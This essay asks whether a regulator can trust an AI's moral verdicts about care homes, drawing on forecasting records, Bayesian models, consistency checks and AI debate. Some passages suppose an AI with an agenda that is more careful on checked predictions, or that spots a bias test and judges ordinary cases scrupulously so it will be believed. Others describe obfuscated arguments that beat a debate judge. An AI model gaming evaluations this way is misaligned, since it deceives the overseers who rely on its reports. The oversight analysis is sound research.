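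The regulator can apply the same method to K by changing details of a home's records that could not matter morally, such as the typeface of the menus, the street number or the hum of the boilers. If changing the typeface turns a not-K home into a K home, the regulator can reject the moral claim at once. If no such change makes a difference, the AI has passed a real test, though an easy one. It is harder to test whether the verdict changes when something that does matter changes. Testers know to add the surprise party in the case of the lie, but for K they would have to ask the AI what to change, and so would be relying on the AI's own account of K to check its verdicts.

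## Whether a good record of predictions makes the AI a moral authority

Suppose the AI's forecasts keep coming true, about depression, coat pegs and much else. The regulator might then stop trying to check the moral claim and simply believe it, as a patient believes a doctor who has cured them before. The reasoning would be:

1. The AI's predictions about care homes have nearly all come true.
2. So the AI is an expert.
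3. The AI says that not-K homes wrong their residents.
4. Experts are usually right about the things they are experts on.
5. So not-K homes probably wrong their residents.

The second step is flawed because it leaves out what the AI is an expert on. The AI's record shows that it is an expert at predicting what will happen in care homes, but the conclusion follows only if it is an expert on right and wrong.

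### The eclipse of 2130

Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a *novice*, someone who knows little about a field, could reasonably trust one supposed expert over another. Novices can listen to the experts' arguments, ask whether other experts agree, look at credentials, find out who has something to gain, and examine the experts' past answers. Goldman thinks past answers may be the best evidence of the five, but judging whether those answers were right seems to require the knowledge a novice lacks.

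His solution uses a distinction between *esoteric* statements, whose truth only experts can assess, and *exoteric* ones, which anyone can assess. An esoteric statement can become exoteric over time. In 2000, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will know. If someone gets many such questions right, novices can infer that the person has some special way of knowing, even if they have no idea what it is. Luck is a poor explanation when each question has many possible answers, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will help a patient.

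The depression forecast fits this pattern well, since only the AI can make it in January and anyone can read the count in December. The moral claim that "not-K homes wrong their residents" doesn't fit. Goldman limits the eclipse argument to statements that novices understand but can't assess, which excludes statements they don't understand. People in 2000 knew what an eclipse was, but nobody knows what K is, so novices don't understand the moral claim.

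An expert can earn trust even with words that make no sense to the listener. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* gives a joke version of one of Goldman's examples, in which a repairman says that the whombulator is causing the figgle to spile. If the machine works after the repair, the customer has good reason to think that the repairman knew what was wrong with it. Similarly, if depression falls when homes become K, the inspectors have good reason to think that K affects mood, whatever K is. But the AI also claims that a home that is not K wrongs people even when they fare no worse, and no result that an ordinary observer could see will ever show whether that claim is right.

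### Who marks the moral answers?

In 2007 the philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that all moral advice faces a version of this difficulty, which he called the *credentials problem*. As Nguyen explains it, a moral expert produces sound advice and good reasons, but recognising either takes moral judgement. People therefore can't tell the expert from a fraud unless they already have that judgement, in which case they don't need the expert.

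Nguyen replies that almost nobody is a complete moral novice. In one of his cases, a person who generally judges well but tends to miss racial insensitivity asks a friend, Jed, about a Halloween costume. Jed has judged well wherever the two could compare their judgments, so the person trusts him about the costume too. Testing the AI on 1,000 familiar cases relies on the same reasoning. That reasoning is safer with Jed, because many other people can see what is wrong with the costume and could say so if he were mistaken.

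Nguyen worries that people whose judgement is already bad will tend to choose bad advisers, who will make it worse. A regulator that cared too much about costs might prefer an AI that also gave costs too much weight, and then accept its advice that the cheapest homes wrong nobody.

McGrath, who thinks that observations can support moral claims, also finds moral experts hard to identify. In *Sarah McGrath*, an interview by Pierson and Gibert for their bioethics podcast, she attributes this to the lack of an *independent check*, a way to tell whether experts are right without relying on their own judgement. People can check a weather app by going outside, and a cobbler by looking at the shoes. But to decide whether Peter Singer, a utilitarian, is a better judge than Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, they have to use their own moral judgement. McGrath thinks moral expertise differs from other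 kinds only in degree here, because social unrest may be some evidence of injustice, as Railton also thought.

This lack of a check may help explain why deferring to moral experts seems strange. McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, presents that strangeness as a puzzle for people who believe in objective moral facts. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* illustrates it with two examples. Luc believes Tartu is in Estonia because a geography expert told him so, which seems unobjectionable. John believes eating meat is permissible, but only because Stephanie, whom he considers a moral expert, told him so, and that seems suspicious. Yet if there are moral facts, some people should know more of them than others, and trusting those people should be no odder than trusting a geographer.

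The paper's own explanation is that people in John's position are deferring to someone no better placed than they are. If so, nothing would be wrong with deferring to an AI that was better placed, but the regulator would still have to find out whether its AI met that condition.

McGrath's puzzle concerns *pure* moral deference, where both people know the same non-moral facts. It doesn't arise for a student who believes a history professor about which Nazi was the worst, because the student is relying on the professor's knowledge of what each man did. The regulator's position is somewhere between John's and the student's. Like the professor, the AI knows something that its audience doesn't, but it can't pass it on. So the regulator has to trust it both to have noticed a real difference and to have judged that difference as a good person would. The forecasts show that the AI noticed something,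 but they don't measure how well it judged what it noticed.

In 2012 Martin Hoffmann applied the tests that philosophers had developed for identifying experts in the empirical sciences, including Goldman's, to morality. He concluded that none of them was suitable. He still thought ethicists could reasonably sit on committees, since there are tasks they can do there. The regulator's AI would do badly on most of the tests, because nobody can follow its arguments about K and no institution could certify it as a judge of wrongs that the examiners don't understand.

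Sometimes people can check a field indirectly, through another field that relies on it. Nguyen can't assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can tell whether a reactor works. He doubts that any field depends on morality in this way. An AI's forecasting might be an exception, if the AI predicted depression by first working out in which homes people are wronged. Researchers could test for this by disabling whatever part of the AI makes moral judgements and seeing whether its forecasts get worse.

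Even if they did get worse, the comparison with physics would be imperfect. A reactor would probably fail if the physics behind it were badly wrong. But if the AI had found a good predictor of depression and mistakenly called it a moral wrong, its forecasts would still come true.

### Can a novice read the record?

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Erkenntnis, 2024), Levy argues that novices can't use tests like Goldman's in the way he hoped, even to judge experts on factual matters. Track records, for example, are often hard to assess. Economists and epidemiologists still disagree about whether pandemic lockdowns did more good than harm, and researchers disagree about how the 2008 recession affected death rates. If the experts can't settle who was right, a novice has little hope of doing so. Levy adds that when a track record is easy to read, people have usually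 read it already and the dispute is over.

Levy accepts that people use credentials, track records and similar evidence to decide whom to believe, but he thinks they mostly use it to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. A person who trusts the wrong institutions will apply the same tests and end up trusting the wrong experts. Levy compares a novice who tries to do more than extend existing trust to a physicist who announces the answer to a question in epidemiology. Philosophers call this *epistemic trespassing*.

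This seems too pessimistic about the depression forecast. The sealed file fixes in advance what counts as success, so the regulator isn't comparing rival accounts of a disputed past. It does have to trust the nurses and the statisticians, but it does so for ordinary reasons independent of the AI.

Levy's argument has more force against the step from forecasting to morality. He points out that if a mechanic's new brake pads work well, that shows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the car needed new ones. Similarly, if depression falls in homes rebuilt on the AI's instructions, the regulator learns that the AI knows how to reduce depression, but not that the homes were wronging anybody before. To treat a forecasting record as a sign of good moral judgement, the regulator would have to know how often the two go together in AIs, and there is no established expert to ask.

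A track record may mislead a group even when everyone can read it correctly. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tossed the coin once per round and could see exactly how accurate everyone's past predictions had been. In one version, the scientists relied only on their own tosses, while in another they also gave weight to the opinions of those with the best records.

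In the model, listening to the best performers made the community less accurate overall and worse at recognising its real experts, because members settled too early on the opinions of a few. The model covers only factual questions, but the regulator could face a similar problem. If rival AIs start copying forecasts from whichever system is ahead, they could all end up relying on one that was just lucky early on.

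### Advice that makes lives go better

Amber Riaz proposed an independent check on moral experts in 2021. The idea, which Riaz calls *Feedback*, is to look at what happens to people who take the advice:

1. Someone with a moral problem asks an adviser what to do, and does it.
2. Afterwards that person's life changes noticeably for the better or for the worse.
3. People who know them well can see that nothing else important changed in that period.
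4. Given what everybody knows about how lives go, a change for the better suggests that the advice was right.
5. If this happens in a high proportion of cases, the best explanation is that the adviser has moral knowledge.

Suppose a man asks an older neighbour whether he has a duty to take in his difficult father. The neighbour says no, but that he does owe his father a visit every Sunday. A year later, father and son are on better terms than they have been for decades, and the son's job, health and marriage are much as they were. One such case might be luck. If most of the neighbour's advice turns out this way, people will reasonably start to think that he understands what family members owe each other.

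This is a good answer to Cholbi. People need some moral judgement to recognise that the son's life has improved, but Riaz argues that this judgement is too basic to make the adviser redundant. Many people can see that a family has stopped fighting without knowing how to stop the fighting themselves. Riaz's examples are set in a fairly traditional, close-knit community, where people know enough about each other's lives to notice such changes and rule out other causes.

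The regulator could do something similar by following the AI's advice in 100 homes, on everything from visiting hours to how staff should break bad news, and matching each with a similar home that it leaves alone. Suppose that after two years the residents are doing better in 80 of the advised homes than in their matches. By Riaz's reasoning, the AI probably knows something about how people should treat old people.

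Skill at forecasting, rather than moral knowledge, could explain a good record, and this explanation is much stronger for an AI than for a villager. A villager can't foresee how a family quarrel will develop without a lot of wisdom about people, so moral knowledge is a natural explanation of a villager's success. The AI is such a good forecaster that it could predict how happy the residents would be under each policy and recommend whichever made them happiest. Riaz holds that practical advice must rest on some knowledge of what is good or right, not only on facts. That is plausible, but the AI would need to know only that happiness is better than misery. Nearly everyone knows that, and it doesn't qualify them to judge K.

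Feedback is also much better suited to derivative importance than to final importance, because ending a wrong that leaves nobody worse off wouldn't improve anyone's life. For example, if a care worker stops secretly reading a resident's letters, the resident notices no difference.

Feedback might even count against a correct verdict. Suppose the AI is right about K, and the regulator therefore rebuilds a not-K home. The frail residents have to move out for six months, and several never recover their spirits. The people who know them would see lives get worse after the regulator followed the AI's advice, and would see no benefit.

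Riaz accepts that the right thing to do is often not what is good for the person who does it. A nurse who reports a cruel manager may be doing the right thing and lose her job for it. So Feedback can identify a moral expert only from cases where doing the right thing is also good for the person, and the AI has told the regulator that K isn't such a case.

### Four kinds of AI

A simple model shows how little a good forecasting record supports treating the AI as a moral authority. Suppose the regulator thinks its AI must be one of four kinds. A *sound moral judge* forecasts accurately and also judges right and wrong well. An *accurate forecaster without moral insight* calls the not-K homes wrong because of something in its training text. An *accurate forecaster with an agenda* says whatever serves its own goals or its owner's. A *poor forecaster* usually predicts wrongly.

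The regulator gives these kinds probabilities of 0.30, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.10. The three accurate kinds make successful predictions 95 per cent of the time, and the poor forecaster 30 per cent. After five successes in a row, Bayes' rule gives

P(sound judge | five successes) = (0.30 × 0.95⁵) / (0.90 × 0.95⁵ + 0.10 × 0.30⁵) ≈ 0.333

where 0.90 is the combined probability of the three accurate kinds. The figures for all four are:

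| Kind of AI | Before any test | After one success | After five successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound moral judge | 0.30 | 0.322 | 0.333 |
| Accurate forecaster without moral insight | 0.50 | 0.537 | 0.555 |
| Accurate forecaster with an agenda | 0.10 | 0.107 | 0.111 |
| Poor forecaster | 0.10 | 0.034 | 0.0003 |

The successful predictions rule out the possibility that the AI is a poor forecaster, and its share of the probability goes to the other three possibilities in proportion to what they already had. After that, there is none left to redistribute, so a thousand more successes would still leave the probability that the AI is a sound judge at one in three.

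The limit is the same if the regulator starts out more suspicious. If it thinks there is a 0.70 chance that the AI is a poor forecaster, and shrinks the other probabilities in proportion, the probability that the AI is a sound moral judge rises from 0.10 to nearly 0.33, a much bigger rise than before. The limit depends on the share of accurate forecasters that are sound moral judges, which the regulator assumed to be one in three before it ran any tests.

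The effect on K itself is smaller still. Say the regulator already knows that K is real. It thinks a sound judge who said that K mattered would be right 90 per cent of the time, and that with any other kind of AI a real K has a 5 per cent chance of mattering. Then the chance that K matters is

Before the test: 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.305

After five successes: 0.333 × 0.90 + 0.667 × 0.05 ≈ 0.333

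A year of excellent forecasts has added about three percentage points.

The model may overstate the case for trusting the AI. An AI with an agenda wants to be believed, so it may take more care over predictions that people will check. If its predictions succeed 99 per cent of the time and a sound judge's succeed 95 per cent of the time, each success is slight evidence that the AI has an agenda. An AI with an agenda starts a third as probable as a sound judge, and after 20 successes in a row it is about three-quarters as probable.

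### Do good forecasters make good judges?

The model may also underestimate the AI, because it assumes that moral insight doesn't help with forecasting. An AI that understands what contempt does to people might predict depression better than one that doesn't. Suppose the forecaster without moral insight succeeds only 90 per cent of the time, while the other figures stay the same. The probability that the AI is a sound judge then rises to 0.38 after five successes and to 0.53 after 20. Even a weak link between factual and moral reliability would therefore make a long record much stronger evidence of sound moral judgment.

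There are reasons to expect a link between good forecasting and good moral judgement. Many moral mistakes rest on factual ones. For example, some of Bentham's opponents believed that sex between men would shrink the population, and someone with better facts would have had one less reason to agree with them. Forecasting and moral judgement also draw on some of the same habits, such as noticing details, considering the other side and not believing things just because they are convenient.

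Singer has proposed that a moral expert reasons logically, understands moral concepts, knows the main ethical theories, is well informed about the facts and has time to think. When Pierson and Gibert put these criteria to McGrath, she answered that students who had paid attention in an introductory course would meet them. Philosophy professors meet them to a much higher degree and still disagree about all kinds of moral questions, so some of them must be wrong. A capable AI would also meet all of Singer's criteria.

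Someone can also understand how people react to being wronged without knowing what wrongs them. A successful con artist has to be good at predicting shame, trust and loyalty. An AI could likewise represent contempt and its effects in great detail without treating contempt as a reason to do or say anything. Cholbi required moral experts to be motivated by their own judgements, which would rule out such an AI. The regulator can't tell whether its AI meets that requirement by counting depressed residents.

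Any link between predictive skill and moral judgement in people may not exist in AIs, because people learn about facts and morals together. A child who takes another child's toy sees how the other child reacts and usually finds out what an adult thinks of it. Developers can train an AI on millions of forecasts that later events prove right or wrong, but for moral judgements they have only the approval of the people who rate the AI's answers. The AI could therefore become far better than humans at forecasting while its moral judgement got no better than its raters'.

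Better facts help least with the AI's claim about final importance, which is the main claim the regulator needs to settle. Two inspectors could know every consequence of secretly reading a resident's letters and still disagree about whether it wrongs the resident. The regulator should therefore give the AI's record of predictions some weight when a moral question depends on what will happen, but very little when judging the claim about final importance.

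Researchers could partly measure the link between forecasting and moral judgment by scoring many AIs on forecasts and on new moral cases that people can judge for themselves. If the better forecasters were also the better moral judges, that would be a reason to raise the figure of one in three. This evidence would cover only the kind of moral question that people can judge.

### Telling the kinds apart

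The regulator needs evidence that a sound judge would be more likely to produce than other accurate forecasters would. McGrath has suggested one kind. Suppose two people have often disagreed about moral questions, and one of them, after more thought and experience, has usually come to accept the other's view. That person now has some reason to think the other is more likely to be right where they still disagree.

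This lets the regulator collect a moral track record for the AI. The regulator could list 20 cases that people can understand and in which they at first thought the AI was wrong, such as the home whose kind staff did everything for residents, even pouring tea for those who could have poured their own. It could then keep these people away from the AI for some months and ask them again. Suppose they now agree with the AI in 15 of the 20 cases.

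Suppose a sound judge would win people over 75 per cent of the time and a forecaster without moral insight only 40 per cent. The result then favours the sound judge over that forecaster by

(0.75 / 0.40)¹⁵ × (0.25 / 0.60)⁵ ≈ 156 to 1

Assume that the AI with an agenda judges ordinary cases as well as the sound judge does. After the five forecasts, the probability that the AI is the sound judge is 0.33. Twenty moral disagreements raise it to about 0.74, which no number of forecasts could do.

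The figures are invented, and 40 per cent may be too low, because some forecasters without moral insight may still be able to predict what people will accept after reflection. If half of those without insight can do this as well as a sound judge, the 0.74 falls to 0.46.

After the more favourable result, most of the remaining probability, 0.25, is that the AI has an agenda. Another of Goldman's tests, looking at what an expert stands to gain, is useful here. He cites an analysis of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The regulator could look for the same pattern by giving fresh copies of the AI identical records under different owners' names, sometimes including the AI's own developer. If the AI judges that a home wrongs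 its residents under other owners but not under the developer, the regulator has evidence of an agenda.

A clean result would be less informative, because an AI with goals beyond its owner's profit might have no reason to favour the developer's homes. It could also recognise the test, then give the same verdict every time and judge the 20 ordinary cases scrupulously so that the regulator would believe it about K.

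## Cross-examining the AI for consistency

An AI that judges ordinary cases well so that people will believe it about K may still contradict itself about K. The regulator can look for contradictions without knowing which homes wrong their residents, just as a lawyer who never saw the crime can notice that two of a witness's answers can't both be true.

### Four checks on K

The simplest check is to change details that shouldn't affect the label. The regulator gives the AI the same home twice, the second time with the residents renamed, the rooms renumbered and the floor plan mirrored. If the AI calls one version K and the other not-K, at least one label is wrong.

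The regulator can also test whether the AI's rankings are consistent. Suppose the AI says that home 12 wrongs its residents more than home 31, home 31 more than home 54, and home 54 more than home 12. A regulator with money to fix only the worst home couldn't act on this, because whichever home it chose, the AI would call another one worse. A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin, think "worse than" can sometimes go in a circle like this, but most would say that the AI has made a mistake. An AI that picked the worse home of each pair at random would produce a circle in a quarter of all trios, but one that ranked homes by street number would never produce one, so this test wouldn't detect it.

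The probabilities that a claim is true and that it is false must add up to 1. If the AI gives home 12 a 0.7 chance of wronging its residents, and in another session gives a 0.5 chance that it doesn't, the total is 1.2 and at least one figure must change. The regulator can check this even though nobody will ever find out whether home 12 wrongs its residents in the way the AI means.

Finally, the regulator can question separate copies of the AI. Suppose one copy says that home 12 is not-K only because of how the night staff hand over to the day staff. The regulator asks a second copy, which hasn't seen that answer, whether a different handover would make home 12 a K home. If the second copy says no, one of them has misdescribed K.

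### Chess, forecasts and bail

Software engineers have long tested programs in this way. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed doing the same for AI systems whose answers people can't grade. Each check uses questions that people can verify are related, and whose right answers must therefore be related in a particular way, even if nobody knows what those answers are. This assumes that right answers exist. Someone who thinks there are no moral facts couldn't say that one of the AI's verdicts must be false if it contradicts itself about K, but could still object that nobody can follow contradictory advice.

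The researchers first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Leela rates a position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. When there are no pawns on the board and neither side can castle, turning the board round makes no difference to the game, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of them and by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a move, then put Black's chance at zero after that move was played. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before answering reduced inconsistencies by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. When the researchers used a program to search for inconsistencies instead of picking positions at random, they found up to nine times as many.

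They then put 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 versions, to two language models. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model broke a rule badly, by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6 | 10.9 |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8 | 12.5 |
| Records and running totals never go backwards | 42.0 | 16.0 |
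| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6 | 58.8 |

GPT-4 was much more consistent than the older model on the first three rules but only slightly better on the fourth, which involves four related forecasts.

For the legal test, Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and made ten altered versions of each, some better and some worse. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. In 78 cases (5 per cent), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a *worse* one. The regulator could copy this design by adding a secretly opened letter to home 12's file. If the AI had said that home 12 wronged its residents, it should still say so after this change. This check relies on people's judgement that opening the letter is wrong, so it isn't purely logical.

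When two of Leela's ratings contradict each other, one must be wrong, but Leela would still beat anyone who pointed this out. Similarly, an occasional contradiction about ordinary homes would be a weak reason to dismiss the AI altogether, but a contradiction about the home that the regulator is about to rebuild would be a strong reason to delay rebuilding it. If the regulator finds no contradictions, some may still exist, as Fluri and colleagues warn.

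### Does consistency go with accuracy?

If consistent AIs were usually right, the regulator could treat consistency as a sign of truth. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this by comparing how inconsistent models were with how accurate their forecasts were. One of their ten checks required the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, to equal the chance of both. On questions from forecasting websites, the size of a model's violations of this check correlated at 0.92 with the size of its forecasting errors. The check that the chances of A and not-A add up to 1 was a much weaker guide to accuracy. Its correlation was 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions written from news articles, where the more consistent models tended to be less accurate.

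Part of the link between consistency and accuracy arises because better models are better at both. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks they had built it to pass, but it did not reliably become more accurate or do better on other checks. A forecaster can pass seven of the ten checks without any information about the events, by answering "50 per cent" to every question.

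Models still fail such checks. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about share prices and treated the answers as betting odds. One model gave a share's return a 0.40 chance of falling in one range, a 0.38 chance of falling in the next, and a 0.82 chance of falling in either. Someone could buy the first two bets for 0.78, sell the third for 0.82, and profit whatever the share did. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a *Dutch book*, and a larger guaranteed profit means the forecasts are less coherent.

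The guaranteed profit was about a hundred times larger for the least coherent model than for the most coherent. The models' accuracy varied much less, but ranking them by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by coherence, with a correlation of 0.91. Andrews and Sarkar nonetheless insist that "coherence is not accuracy". For example, a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly coherent but almost certainly wrong.

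They also found that contradictions nearly vanished when they asked their main model all 14 questions about a share at once. The regulator should therefore ask its questions in separate sessions, because an AI that sees them together can make its answers consistent with each other. The regulator should also use hard checks, because *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did very well on two simple ones.

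Making an AI's answers consistent does little by itself to make them more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of removing contradictions from GPT-5.1's forecasts. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set of numbers removed every contradiction but reduced the error by only 2.8 per cent. Having a language model reconcile them without special training also removed every contradiction but increased the error by 4 per cent. The paper's own method trains a small model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and settle the differences. It removed most of the contradictions and reduced the error by 9.3 per cent, but by only 2.7 per cent when the reasoning was withheld. So removing a contradiction helps most when it makes someone re-examine the evidence, which the regulator can't do with K because nobody can follow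 the AI's reasons.

Developers can also train for consistency directly, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews evidence that this works. An AI trained this way would pass more of the regulator's checks, but its results might reflect the training more than they reflect K.

### Consistent morals

All these studies concern forecasts, which eventually turn out right or wrong. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) tested consistency on 10,000 moral questions, such as when it is worth fighting a losing battle. They had a language model reword each question five times and collected answers from 11 models. They also had a language model write down the rule each answer seemed to follow, such as "you should give money to the poor". They then measured how similar each model's answers and the rules behind them stayed when the wording changed. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency,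 GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest, at 0.681, while the more capable GPT-4 scored 0.641.

The moral questions had no answer key, so Bonagiri and colleagues used two other sets of questions, on common misconceptions and common sense, to test whether more consistent models were more accurate. They found no significant correlation. On the misconception questions, the most consistent model, Falcon, got 34 per cent right, while the less consistent Mistral got 57 per cent. In one family of models, accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 31 to 71 per cent as the models got bigger, while consistency fell slightly.

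This seems to conflict with the correlation of 0.91 for share prices, but the two studies measured different things. Bonagiri and colleagues only tested whether answers stayed consistent when questions were reworded, which Paleka and colleagues also found to be a fairly poor guide to accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar checked whether answers to many related questions fitted together. The *SaGE* comparison covered only nine models, all now old, and relied on other language models to reword the questions and write the rules. It is still a reason not to assume that a morally consistent AI is morally right.

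Bonagiri and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 a human-written rule to follow in each answer, which raised its consistency from 0.438 to 0.548. Following a bad rule would probably have raised its consistency too.

### Letting a second AI ask the questions

The inspectors may not know which questions would expose a mistake about K, but another AI might. In *AI debate*, two AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They break a large claim into smaller ones and focus on those they dispute, until they reach one the judge can settle directly. For example, a dispute about a long computer program might come down to which version of a library is installed, which the judge can look up.

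A debater can avoid losing by being vague. Suppose the AI argues that not-K homes are "closed", and that closed homes wrong their residents. If "closed" means that visitors need an appointment, not-K homes may be closed, but it is doubtful that this wrongs the residents. If it means that residents can never go out, closed homes do wrong their residents, but not-K homes aren't closed. The AI can switch between the two meanings depending on which claim is challenged.

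*Debate update* describes a remedy called *cross-examination*, which Barnes and Christiano developed in trials with human debaters. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what an ambiguous word in the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know which claim is under attack. If the copy sticks to one meaning, the opponent attacks the claim that is false under that meaning. If its answers vary, the opponent shows them to the judge.

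This works well against vagueness, but Barnes and Christiano found a harder problem, *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, although neither can find the mistake. In their simplest example, a debater argues that an enormous number has no prime factors because it has none below a certain size and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but the opponent can't say which without finding a factor, which may take more computing power than it has. Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge, but they could build less obvious ones for every physics question they studied.

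The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. An expert may know something is true through concepts and experience that a layperson lacks. The expert then has to give the layperson a different and much longer argument, and may be unable to find a mistake in it. The AI's pages about K could be honest and still look just like an obfuscated argument.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules to deal with this. One AI, the *prover*, divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the *estimator*, only has to estimate how probable each smaller claim is, not find the mistake. The prover must then challenge one of the estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find anything wrong with the estimates, the estimator wins. Brown-Cohen and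 colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power. They have since corrected a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier version.

The drawback is that the AI will lose some debates in which its claim is true. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a *stable* argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Suppose the case against not-K homes has 100 independent steps, all of which must be true. The whole case has a 0.90 chance of being true if each step has a 0.999 chance, but only a 0.37 chance if each step has a 0.99 chance. Nobody can judge a step about K finely enough to tell 0.99 from 0.999, so the AI would lose this debate even if it were right.

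Both kinds of debate depend on a human who can judge the last small claim. An inspector can check whether residents of home 12 can go out. But if the dispute comes down to whether people who are no worse off are wronged by a feature nobody can grasp, the inspector can't judge that claim any better than the original one.

Debate still seems better than questioning the AI alone. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), experiments have found that judges do worse with a single adviser than with a debate when the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Human advisers caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the evidence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), watching a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41 per cent to only 58 per cent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026)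 cites tests in which debate did better than the other methods of supervision, but every method worked less well as the supervised AI became stronger.

The regulator could have a second AI argue that K is morally trivial. Even if the inspectors couldn't follow the arguments, they could notice if one AI always had a reply and the other often didn't. Goldman thinks this is a sign of greater expertise, but not a conclusive one. He puts even less weight on quick, smooth answers, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. In AIs, speed and polish are no evidence of expertise, because every modern language model has them.

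### Three witnesses or one?

Suppose that three AIs all say that K matters. The regulator starts by giving this a 0.1 chance of being true. Each AI affirms a true claim of this kind 70 per cent of the time and a false one 20 per cent of the time. After one AI has spoken, the probability is

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.28

If the other two reach their verdicts independently, it becomes

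(0.1 × 0.7³) / (0.1 × 0.7³ + 0.9 × 0.2³) ≈ 0.83

If the other AIs are copies that always agree with the first, the regulator already knows what they will say, so the probability stays at 0.28, even with a thousand copies.

Goldman makes this point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. He also shows that the followers needn't be so obedient. Suppose a follower repeats the guru's opinions only 80 per cent of the time, but does so equally often whether they are true or false. Goldman calls this follower a *non-discriminating reflector*, and the follower's agreement adds nothing. Someone's agreement counts as extra evidence only if that person would be more likely to agree with the guru when the guru is right:

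P(second agrees | first affirms, claim true) > P(second agrees | first affirms, claim false)

AIs from different companies probably fall somewhere between copies and independent witnesses, because they learn from much of the same text. Say the second and third AIs each repeat the first one's verdict half the time and otherwise judge for themselves. The probability that K matters is then:

| Relation to the first AI | One AI affirms | Two affirm | Three affirm |
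|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Repeat its verdict half the time | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Exact copies | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Independent confirmation is easier to get for D than for M. If a second company's AI, working from its own recordings, divided the homes in the same way, K would probably be real, since two systems are unlikely to share the same quirk by chance. If the AIs also agreed that not-K homes wrong their residents, that agreement might only reflect a way of talking about injustice that both learned from the same books.

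Philosophers have asked more generally whether statements that fit together are likely to be true. In *Against Coherence* (2005), Erik Olsson argues that agreement among witnesses makes a claim more probable only if each witness has some credibility alone and the witnesses are at least partly independent. If the three AIs were as likely to affirm a false claim as a true one, their agreement would leave the probability at 0.1.

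Even good, independent witnesses don't make the more coherent story the more probable one in every case. Olsson proved a result of this kind, as Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann had in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). They showed that no way of measuring how well statements fit together can guarantee it, even with everything else equal. A pair of invented stories shows the difficulty. Each consists of three statements and starts with a 0.05 chance of being wholly true:

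| | One statement false | Two false | All three false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Story B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The statements in story A tend to be false together, while those in story B are more often a mixture of true and false. Three independent witnesses each vouch for one statement in a story. If they affirm truths 70 per cent of the time and falsehoods 20 per cent, story A is slightly more probable, at 0.32 to 0.30. If they affirm falsehoods only 7 per cent of the time, story B is more probable, at 0.65 to 0.61. The order reverses because the witnesses are more reliable, although each story is as coherent as before. The regulator therefore can't rank rival accounts of K by their coherence without first knowing how reliable the AIs are about K.

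### An AI with every verdict reversed

A second AI could give the opposite verdict to the regulator's AI on every home, labeling K homes as wronging their residents and not-K homes as not wronging them. If renaming the residents doesn't change the first AI's verdicts, it wouldn't change the second's. If the first AI's rankings contain no circles, reversing them wouldn't create any. Where the first AI gives a home a 0.7 chance of wronging its residents, the second would give 0.3, so its probabilities would add up too. Copies of the second AI would agree with one another as often as copies of the first. Both AIs would get the same result on each of the four original checks, so the checks can't show which AI is right.

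People can tell the two apart on familiar cases, but only by using human moral judgement, and an AI could agree with people on those cases while having K reversed.

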